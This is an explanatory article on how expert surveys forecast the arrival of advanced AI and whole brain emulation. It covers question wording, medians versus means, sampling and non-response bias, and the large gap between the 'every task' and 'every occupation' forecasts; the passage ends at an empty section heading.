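# Expert surveys on when AI and brain technologies will arrive: how question wording, majorities and minorities shape reported consensus

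## What expert timeline surveys measure, and what "consensus" can mean

In an expert timeline survey, researchers ask people who work in a field when they expect a future technology to exist, or how likely it is to exist by a certain year. Most of these surveys are about artificial intelligence, but a few are about the brain, including whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Journalists and policymakers cite the answers as what "experts think".

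A single survey can produce very different expert timelines depending on how it words the question. In October 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, as part of its recurring Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every human task by 2047, and a 50% chance of machines being able to do every human occupation by 2116. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different respondents, so the 69-year gap came from the wording, not from differences in expertise.

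### A probability by a date

Expert elicitation means collecting judgements, usually as probabilities or dates, from people chosen for their knowledge of a subject. Researchers use it for things that are difficult to measure. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) explain in *Forecasting AI Progress* that some aspects of AI progress are hard to quantify, so the beliefs of well-placed people can serve as evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the method's strength is that respondents know the technical work at first hand. However, Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may not be especially good at forecasting. A well-run survey can therefore accurately show what researchers believe even when those beliefs are wrong.

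The basic unit of an expert timeline survey is the probability that an event will happen by a given date. An expert who says "30% by 2040" means that the event has a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2040. A date alone is much harder to interpret. Suppose an expert thinks the event has a 10% chance of happening by 2032, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. If asked only "when?", this expert could honestly give any of the three years, depending on whether they took the question to mean when the event first becomes a real possibility, when it has an even chance of having happened, or when it is nearly certain to have happened.

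Joining several such points on a graph of probability against year gives a cumulative curve, whose height at any year is the expert's probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve can never fall, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Someone who answers 40% for 2040 and 30% for 2050 has made a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues discarded twelve responses that broke this rule. A steep curve means the expert is confident about the timing. A curve that levels off at 80% leaves a 20% chance that the event never happens.

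Curves also allow fairer scoring. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigned a high probability to something happening by 7 July, when it happened on 14 July. Scored on that deadline alone, the forecast looks bad, though most people would call it close. A whole curve gives a probability for every date, so the score can reflect that the event came only a week late.

In ESPAI, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts fit a smooth curve through them. They then combine the individual curves into a single aggregate forecast for the whole group. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps depend on the analyst's judgement.

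### The median and the quartiles

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Suppose eight experts give the probability of some event by 2040, and their answers are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. With an even number of answers, the median is halfway between the middle two, which here is 40%. Nobody on this panel gave that answer, so "the median expert" may not refer to an actual person.

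The quartiles divide the same queue into quarters. In the example, the lower quartile is 15%, with two experts below it, and the upper quartile is 65%, with two above it. The other four are in between. Quartiles are easy to misread, even in careful work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that one-quarter of a panel "gave" a certain percentage and another quarter "gave" a much lower one, as if everyone in each group had chosen the same number. The two percentages were quartiles, so a quarter of the panel gave the higher figure or more, and a quarter gave the lower figure or less.

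Survey researchers often prefer the median to the mean (the ordinary average) because a few extreme answers hardly move it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, let respondents choose any year from 2012 to 5000. They observe that there could be outliers towards "later" but none towards "earlier", so the mean was always later than the median. For example, five experts who answer 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050 and 3000 have a median of 2045 and a mean of 2234, which is far from every answer. An answer of "never" can't be included in a mean at all because it has no numerical value. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose "never" but left those answers out of their averages, which makes the group look slightly more confident that the technology will arrive than it was.

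For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues averaged all respondents' curves, and 2047 is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. This figure is often called a median. Both *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, call it a "median estimate". The median of the years in which each respondent's own curve reaches 50% could well be different.

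### Unsure experts and divided experts

A survey result can have a wide spread because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree with one another. These are easy to confuse because an averaged curve combines them.

An average of experts' forecasts does not show whether the experts agree. Suppose five experts are each certain of the arrival date, but their dates are 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070. Their average forecast is a 20% chance of arrival by 2030, 40% by 2040, and so on up to 100% by 2070. Five experts who each gave those same probabilities would produce the same average in those years. On the first panel, at least four experts must be wrong, and it would be valuable to find out what the fifth knows. The experts on the second panel have no disagreement to resolve, and none of them knows the date.

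Published charts have the same ambiguity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports the first ESPAI, from 2016, shows a bar for each milestone running from the year its probability reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. The paper describes the bars as respondents' uncertainty, but they were computed from averaged curves, so a long bar may reflect uncertainty within individuals, disagreement between them, or both.

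Many of these charts also show sampling error, usually as a shaded band around the average. The band shows how precisely the survey has estimated the average view, and it narrows as more people answer, even if their predictions differ widely. The band for the 2023 results is narrower than the one for 2022. Grace and colleagues caution in the caption that the larger sample caused this, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

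The difference between doubt and division matters most when a survey comes down to one percentage. "The median expert gives 40%" and "40% of experts believe it" sound like the same finding. Here are three imaginary panels of 100 experts, asked for the probability that a technology will exist by 2050:

| Panel | Answers | Mean | Median | Experts who think it more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
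| Shared doubt | all 100 say 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Certain and split | 40 say 100%, 60 say 0% | 40% | 0% | 40 |
| Two camps | 49 say 10%, 2 say 40%, 49 say 70% | 40% | 40% | 49 |

On the panel with shared doubt, the median expert gives 40% and no expert thinks the technology will probably arrive. On the panel that is certain and split, 40% of experts are certain it will arrive, and the median expert rules it out. The headline "experts put the chance at 40%" would fit the mean of all three panels. The panel of two camps is easy to misread because its mean and median agree, which usually reassures readers, yet only 2% of its experts hold that view. Only the full distribution of answers distinguishes these cases, so a report that gives just the median doesn't let readers judge whether experts agree.

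### Five things people call agreement

Unanimity means that every expert gives the same answer. Near-unanimity allows for a few dissenters, and anyone who uses the term has to say how many. A majority is more than half, and a plurality is the largest group when there is no majority. If 45 out of 100 experts expect a technology before 2040, another 30 expect it between 2040 and 2070, and 25 expect it later, then the 45 are a plurality, and the other 55 disagree with them. The median doesn't measure agreement, though writers often treat it as if it did. In this example it falls between 2040 and 2070, a period that only 30 experts chose.

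In its strict sense, "consensus" means unanimity or something close to it. 80,000 Hours uses the word this way in an example where 30% of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't. The 70% majority is not a consensus, and a passenger would be making a bad mistake to conclude from the lack of consensus that there is nothing to act on. The example is loaded, since staying on the ground is a minor inconvenience and an explosion would be fatal, and few decisions about AI or brain research are so lopsided. Still, it shows that a lack of consensus is itself a finding, because the survey has identified a large minority with a definite view.

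Other writers use "consensus" to mean a majority, or shift between senses. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, set out to test an earlier claim of "clear consensus" in the field, and they discuss the results in terms of consensus, unanimity and majorities. The loosest use implies a consensus without using the word. Grace and colleagues wrote in the summary of their 2016 survey that "Researchers believe there is a 50% chance" of the event by a certain date. The figure comes from a curve averaged across researchers whose individual forecasts, as the same paper notes, varied a great deal, but the wording suggests a shared belief.

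### Michie's poll of 1972

The oldest survey of this kind shows that a single set of answers can be described in several ways. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature* that February. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting progress, so one could only record samples of opinion. In 1972, he had polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to exhibit intelligence at adult human level. They also rated the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, which about half of those who replied thought negligible and most of the others thought substantial.

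Michie gave the timeline answers only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom read five values off it: 0 for five years, 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these as percentages, but the values add up to 62. They look more like head counts, which would mean five of the 67 scientists did not answer.

Later authors have summed up the poll in ways that hardly seem to describe the same data. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, write that a majority expected it to take fifty years or more. If the values are head counts, both are right: 17, 19 and 25 is a rough three-way split, and 44 of 62 is a majority. One could add that the median answer was fifty years, and that the plurality answer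 was more than fifty. (If the values really are percentages of everyone polled, the majority disappears, since 19 and 25 make only 44%.)

Accounts also differ on who was polled. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Michie polled the participants of a lecture series at University College London. Michie's article grew out of lectures there, but he describes the respondents only as British and American computer scientists. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

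### The main surveys since then

Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI up to the time of their own. ESPAI has drawn the most notice. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, recalls in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the report on the first round was the sixteenth "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017. AI Impacts published the fourth round, from 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It describes the survey on its web page as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the project's own list gives a higher number for 2023.

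The newest large effort is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025, the institute has instead put new questions each month to a fixed panel of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. It also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

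| Survey | When asked | Who answered | Respondents | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | British and American computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | 67 | a computing system with intelligence at adult human level |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and highly cited AI authors | 170 | a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human |
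| Grace and colleagues, ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 | machines better and cheaper than human workers at every task; at every occupation |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019, part repeated in March 2020 | authors at the same two conferences, three years on | 524 | machines that together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human |
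| Grace and colleagues, ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | authors at the same two conferences | 738 | as in 2016 |
| Grace and colleagues, ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | as in 2016 |
| AI Impacts, ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | authors at leading AI venues | 1,580 | AI with human-level capabilities |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | August–October 2024 | researchers on the physical basis of memory, and contributors to a computational neuroscience conference | 312 | whole brain emulation of a roundworm, a mouse and a human |
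| LEAP | monthly since June 2025 | a fixed panel of experts | over 300 experts | many events, with new questions each month |

The respondent numbers count everyone who took part, but a given result may be based on fewer answers. Of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 ESPAI, 1,714 answered the question about every task and 774 answered the question about every occupation. Zhang and colleagues received 524 responses but could use only 296 for their forecasts, mostly because the other respondents had skipped the forecasting questions.

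## Choosing whom to ask, and allowing for those who do not answer

Survey respondents are the people on the researchers' list who chose to reply. The list determines which field's members count as "experts". The decision to reply may depend on the opinions the researchers want to measure.

### Four ways to find experts

ESPAI invites everyone who published at certain venues in the previous year. In 2023, these were five conferences and one journal. Anyone can check who published where, so the organisers can't favour people whose views they like. But Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that ESPAI leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues partly tested whether the choice of venues matters when the survey grew from two venues to six. Researchers from the original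 two and those from the other four differed by only about three months on when machines would be able to do every task. The added venues were technical too, so this is little evidence of how ethicists would answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead picks the members of its LEAP panel, so it can include economists and others whom a list of conference authors would miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that repeating a question to the same people shows how individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's first repeat of a question from its opening round. But a hand-picked panel is not a random sample of any larger group, and another organiser might have picked people with a different median forecast. The choice of members matters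 because they disagree a good deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

A meeting is the easiest place to find respondents. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leading people in AI safety and related fields, surveyed those attending, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. Their median probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%. These answers are good evidence of what prominent people in AI safety believe, and poor evidence of what AI researchers believe. Someone who thinks advanced AI is a century away will rarely make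 a career of preventing its dangers, and the organisers then chose whom to invite from among those who had. Even so, the attendees did not agree with one another: their probabilities of extinction or disempowerment ran from 5% to 95%. (Conference authors have passed a weaker filter of the same kind, since people who expect AI to go nowhere tend to work on something else.)

A professional association's membership list reaches people who may never attend a conference. The Greek association that Müller and Bostrom used admits only published researchers, so its list could represent AI research in Greece, but hardly AI research worldwide. The people Müller and Bostrom reached through a philosophy conference mostly did no technical work and were often critical of large claims about easy progress. If a survey pools such groups, its median depends on how many people from each group reply.

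### Are AI researchers experts on timelines?

An AI researcher can tell which methods are improving and which have stalled. But the date at which machines could do every job also depends on investment, chip supply and regulation, and a specialist in computer vision has no special knowledge of these. Grace and colleagues cite earlier research in which subject experts forecast poorly. Only 7.6% of their own respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI might arrive.

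In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) raise the more fundamental objection that ESPAI wrongly treats researchers as having special insight into the future. They cite work in sociology suggesting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step away. Their own survey asked researchers mainly about their concerns and values. Karanam, a member of the team, writes that the answers were valuable as evidence of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

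Katja Grace makes the case for asking anyway in AI Impacts' FAQ, published in October 2025. Every policy on AI already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and she argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated one. That seems right, but it is also a reason to ask other informed people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* put the same questions to economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, so on that question, at least, technical knowledge of AI made no visible difference to the median.

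### How ESPAI recruited researchers in 2023

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459. The survey had 3,270 visitors, and 2,778 of them, or 15% of the people with working addresses, answered at least one question.

To reach that 15%, the team announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid respondents $50 for about 16 minutes of work. They had first tested the payment by offering it to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered it to everyone. Payment also helps because it attracts people who have no interest in the subject. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it named the organisers' affiliations and linked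 to their earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, with around 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. However, an ordinary response rate doesn't show that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

To check for differences, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. People in Asia, described in Grace's FAQ as those who did their undergraduate study there, were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the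 list.

A difference in response rates distorts the result only if the groups also hold different opinions. Mitchell ignored her own invitation because she doesn't answer strangers' requests for more work. She guessed that junior people would be more likely to reply, and the citation figures support her guess. Yet 59% of the highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, compared with 58% of all respondents, so seniority hardly matters for that question. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field.

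Place of study matters more. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines that could do every task to arrive 11 years earlier than other respondents did. They made up about 39% of those who answered that question and gave their region. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise this to about 46%. As a rough estimate, that 7-point increase would bring the overall forecast forward by less than a year.

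These checks cover only what a stranger can look up. Nobody lists their AI timeline on a university web page.

### A larger survey with a lower response rate

O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2024 and first published the results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). They wrote to a random selection of people who had posted AI-related work since 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of journal publication. This reaches a wider population than ESPAI does, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team offered no payment and sent two reminders.

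They report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both are correct, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted everyone who started the survey and Grace counted only the responses that they analysed. ESPAI's 15% also leaves out the addresses that failed. Dividing by all the addresses on each list allows a fairer comparison:

| | ESPAI 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the list | 20,066 | 99,516 |
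| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Responses in the final dataset | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI's rate is at least twice as high in every row. Grace also complains that the other team apparently excluded 20% of its completed surveys and reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only completed surveys with recorded consent, and accept that some self-selection is likely.

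Surveys of the same kind of researcher can have very different response rates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of researchers who had published in 2022 at top machine learning conferences, several of which were also on ESPAI's list. The invitation was also neutral, describing the survey only as related to AI, and 6.2% of recipients took part.

O'Donovan and colleagues' best-known finding is that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. This does not necessarily contradict ESPAI, where the median respondent gave extinction or a similar disaster a 5% chance, because a researcher can believe that and still worry more about misinformation. Even the most common worry in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, malicious use, came up in only 11% of answers. The low response rate is a reason for caution about the 3%,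 but the two surveys' results could differ this much even if everyone had replied to both.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Critics suspect this bias in ESPAI because AI Impacts, which runs the survey, is known for its interest in existential risk. Researchers who share that interest might recognise the name and take part while sceptics ignore the invitation, which would make the reported risk too high. Other surveys may have the same problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts with a response rate of about 10%, and warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer.

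Grace replies in her FAQ that most recipients could not have known the survey would ask about extinction, since the invitation didn't mention it. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who did begin answering, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question were always the least worried. She also tried different logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

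She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so safety researchers made up at most roughly a tenth of respondents.

Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given the subject "little" or "very little" thought, which meant at most that it had come up in conversation a few times. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction. The median probability they gave for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the overall median does not depend on a committed minority.

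This answers the charge about enthusiasts, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of bias. The group who had thought little about the subject includes only people who replied. A researcher who has barely considered the subject and finds it silly can delete the email, and would then be missing from both medians. The median is also an insensitive test, because many people choose round numbers such as 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9%, so if they are overrepresented, the survey could exaggerate how many researchers give high probabilities even though the median stays at 5%.

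Grace's reply is also about risk and includes no matching test for timelines. An invitation to discuss "the future of AI progress" does not reveal that the survey asks about extinction, but it may well appeal most to people who expect a lot of progress.

### How much difference could non-response make?

Suppose 1,000 researchers are invited to take a survey and 150 reply, a response rate of 15%. Of those 150, 60 hold a certain view, so the survey reports 40%. If people who hold the view were twice as likely to reply, at 24% against 12%, then the 60 came from 250 who hold it and the other 90 came from 750 who don't. The true share among the 1,000 invited is then 25%.

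In general, if *s* is the share among respondents and holders are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). For a reported 40% and an overall response rate of 15%, this gives:

| Holders' response rate compared with others' | Holders who reply | Others who reply | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 10.5% | 21% | 57% |
| equal | 15% | 15% | 40% |
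| one and a half times | 19.5% | 13% | 31% |
| twice | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| three times | 33% | 11% | 18% |

A larger sample does not help. With about 2,700 answers, the random sampling error on a figure of 40% is about 2 percentage points either way. Doubling the number of invitations would reduce that error but would not change any number in the table.

Without any assumption about who replies, the survey establishes very little. The true share of researchers who hold the view could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 850 who did not reply hold it, to 91%, if all of them do. The gap between these limits always equals the share of people who did not reply. At a response rate of 4%, the limits would be about 2% and 98%. Even at a response rate of 70%, which surveys of busy researchers almost never reach, the limits would be 28% and 58%.

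The extremes are unrealistic because 850 people will not all share one opinion. The plausible range depends on how large *k* could be. The largest difference that Grace and colleagues measured, between industry and everyone else, corresponds to a *k* of roughly 1.6. A true share of 18% would require worried researchers to be three times as likely to reply. That seems unlikely when the invitation doesn't mention risk, though nobody has measured *k* for opinions directly.

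A much smaller difference in response rates would still change the main finding on risk. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, their share of everyone invited would be just under half, and the median for the whole group would fall below 5%.

Organisers can check whether people who don't answer hold different views from those who do. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the answers change as more of them reply. In 2024, she gave people who declined the survey a link for explaining why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from research like this. This confirms that some people decline because of their opinions, but 12 answers are too few to show how many.

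### What different groups answer

Choosing a different population can change the result more than any plausible non-response within one. The clearest comparison comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, summarised by Grace and colleagues, because all its participants considered the same question. The other rows in this table differ in wording as well as in who answered:

| Group | Event | Median probability |
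|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | the same | 3% |
| Specialists in existential risk, 2022 tournament | the same | 4.75% |
| Machine learning authors, 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | an extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming human-level AI exists | 2% |
| AI authors, ESPAI 2023 | the same | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

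In the tournament, the specialists' median was more than twelve times the superforecasters'. The gap between Zhang and colleagues' respondents and ESPAI's is harder to explain, since both groups were authors at leading machine learning conferences and were asked about the same outcome. The ESPAI median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, so the gap doesn't look like a trend. The safety leaders' 25% covers disempowerment as well as extinction and doesn't require AI to be the cause, so it is not directly comparable with any other row.

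The safety leaders' date for AGI, 2033, is 14 years earlier than ESPAI's date for AI that can do every task (2047) and 83 years earlier than its date for every occupation (2116). But the summit's organisers asked more than two years later, and they defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, which leaves out the hardest jobs. Concern about AI safety probably doesn't fully explain the early date either, because the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a median best guess of 2032 for AGI from a group with a quite different professional background.

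Other results can be mistaken for timelines but give no date. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In their own survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable. Someone who expects AGI to come from a new method could hold both views, and neither answer shows whether they expect it in ten years or a hundred.

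## Defining the event: every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has used two definitions of machines that match people at everything, one about tasks and one about occupations. Forecasts for occupations have come out 69 to 104 years later than those for tasks, even though the two definitions sound nearly identical.

### The two questions

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines" can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". It defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as achieved "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to "carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people can.

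For both questions, respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also had to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts once someone could build it, even if no employer ever buys it.

The organisers assigned the questions at random, but the two groups' questionnaires differed in other ways. The HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but the FAOL group did not. Only the FAOL group began with questions about particular jobs. Before forecasting FAOL, they forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be replaced and forecast that as well.

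Grace and colleagues report these combined forecasts:

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(They also give 2136 for FAOL in 2016, probably because the summary of the 2016 paper rounds 122 years to 120.)

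The gap is too large and too regular to be chance. Its exact size is less certain, because half of the respondents were asked only about the next 50 years, and analysts had to extend the curves far beyond that to reach the FAOL dates. But the gap also appears in the raw answers. In Adamczewski's tables for 2023, the median respondent expected an even chance of HLMI in 20 years and of FAOL in 70. Among those who gave probabilities instead of dates, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

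Readers rarely hear about the FAOL question. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either forecast. Six gave only the HLMI forecast, and one gave both.

### Why the answers look inconsistent

A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, choosing a treatment, operating and talking to patients. Machines that can do every task can therefore do the surgeon's job and every other job, so HLMI can't arrive before FAOL. The definition of FAOL also uses the word "task" for carrying out a whole occupation. A consistent forecaster would give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI for any year, but the survey found the reverse.

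The contradiction appears even with a single occupation. In 2023, the forecast dates for replacing surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the date for machines that can do every task.

Each respondent was randomly assigned only one of the two questions, so it is very unlikely that the two groups started with such different beliefs. Many respondents would probably have given inconsistent answers if they had seen both questions. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap.

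### Possible explanations

The essay *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by someone who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reviews the main explanations and finds none fully satisfactory. Several can be tested further with the published data.

Fear of a catastrophe could explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts only if respondents were extraordinarily pessimistic. The HLMI group was told to assume that science continues undisrupted and the FAOL group was not, so only the FAOL forecasts should allow for delays from a pandemic or a war. Suppose both groups thought the chance within 20 years was 30% if science continued undisrupted. For the overall chance of FAOL to be 2%, respondents would have to put the probability of undisrupted science at no more than 2/30, or about 7%, which means a chance of at least 93% that a major disruption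 occurs within 20 years. The essay's author also doubts that most people read the wording closely enough to notice the difference.

Another possibility is that people picture tasks as mental work and occupations as including physical work. An early version of the 2023 paper, which the essay quotes, says that this seemed possible from the team's experience of testing questions. If it were the main cause, respondents should have named manual jobs as the last to go. They mostly didn't. Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs into standard categories, and these were the five most common:

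| Category of job named as among the last | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical staff | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Some of these jobs require manual skill, particularly in healthcare and laboratory science. But the largest category is desk work. AI research is also desk work, and respondents already gave it a later date than HLMI.

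The same list helps assess whether trust and law explain the gap. A patient may want a human doctor, and a company may need a human director who can be held responsible. The instructions told respondents to ignore such advantages, but some may have counted them anyway. Healthcare and management together make up about a third of the answers in the table, so this could explain part of the gap. It fits computing and mathematics badly, since proving a theorem doesn't require a licence. Respondents may instead have named work like their own because they know how hard it is.

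"Full automation of labour" also sounds like a change in the economy, so respondents may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines. If so, they expected employers to keep hiring people for more than half a century after machines became better and cheaper. The answers about ordinary jobs make this less likely. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent gave an even chance of automating truck driving within 10 years and retail sales within 13.5. Respondents who were adding decades for adoption would probably not have given such early dates, though they might have started allowing for adoption only when they read the words "full automation".

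The questions about particular jobs probably matter more. Someone who has just named the hardest job they can think of, and put it a century away, can't easily say that all jobs will go sooner. Someone who gets the HLMI question never has to look for the hardest task, and may think only of typical ones. The raw medians from 2016, for respondents who gave dates, show where the delay appears:

| Event | Median years until an even chance |
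|---|---|
| HLMI | 40 |
| AI researcher | 50 |
| A job among the last to go | 100 |
| FAOL | 90 |

Respondents expected AI research to be automatable only 10 years after HLMI. Their forecasts jump much later when they have to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Their forecast for FAOL is close to the one for that job but slightly earlier, which is inconsistent, because all jobs can't be automatable before one of them is. Respondents seem to have given rough impressions of a very distant time.

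The essay's author favours the explanation that respondents picture tasks and occupations differently. A "task" may suggest something narrow with clear instructions, while an occupation includes vague, unwritten responsibilities. The author adds that HLMI respondents may have based their idea of a task on the relatively easy examples elsewhere in the survey. Those examples can't explain the whole gap, because in 2016, according to Grace and colleagues, the HLMI question came near the beginning and the example tasks came much later, yet the gap was still 77 years.

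Adamczewski's analysis gives some evidence that people understood FAOL in different ways. For the years 2080 and 2100, the FAOL forecasts cluster near 0% and near 100%, while the HLMI forecasts don't split as strongly. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so if the split came only from disagreement about technology, it should appear in both groups. It seems more likely that some people read FAOL much as others read HLMI, while the rest took it to mean something far harder.

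A reader who replied to the essay suspects that respondents predict later dates for FAOL because automating every job, including those of managers and politicians, would amount to an AI takeover. But "every task" also includes managing and governing, so this explanation works only if respondents overlook that when they read "task".

These results don't settle which date is closer to what researchers believe. The FAOL group had at least thought about hard cases, which a question about "every" task or job requires. But a third method in the 2023 survey gave a date close to the HLMI one. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance while they had worked in it, then extrapolated that pace. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is weak evidence, because full automation requires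 even the slowest areas to reach that level.

### How to test the explanations

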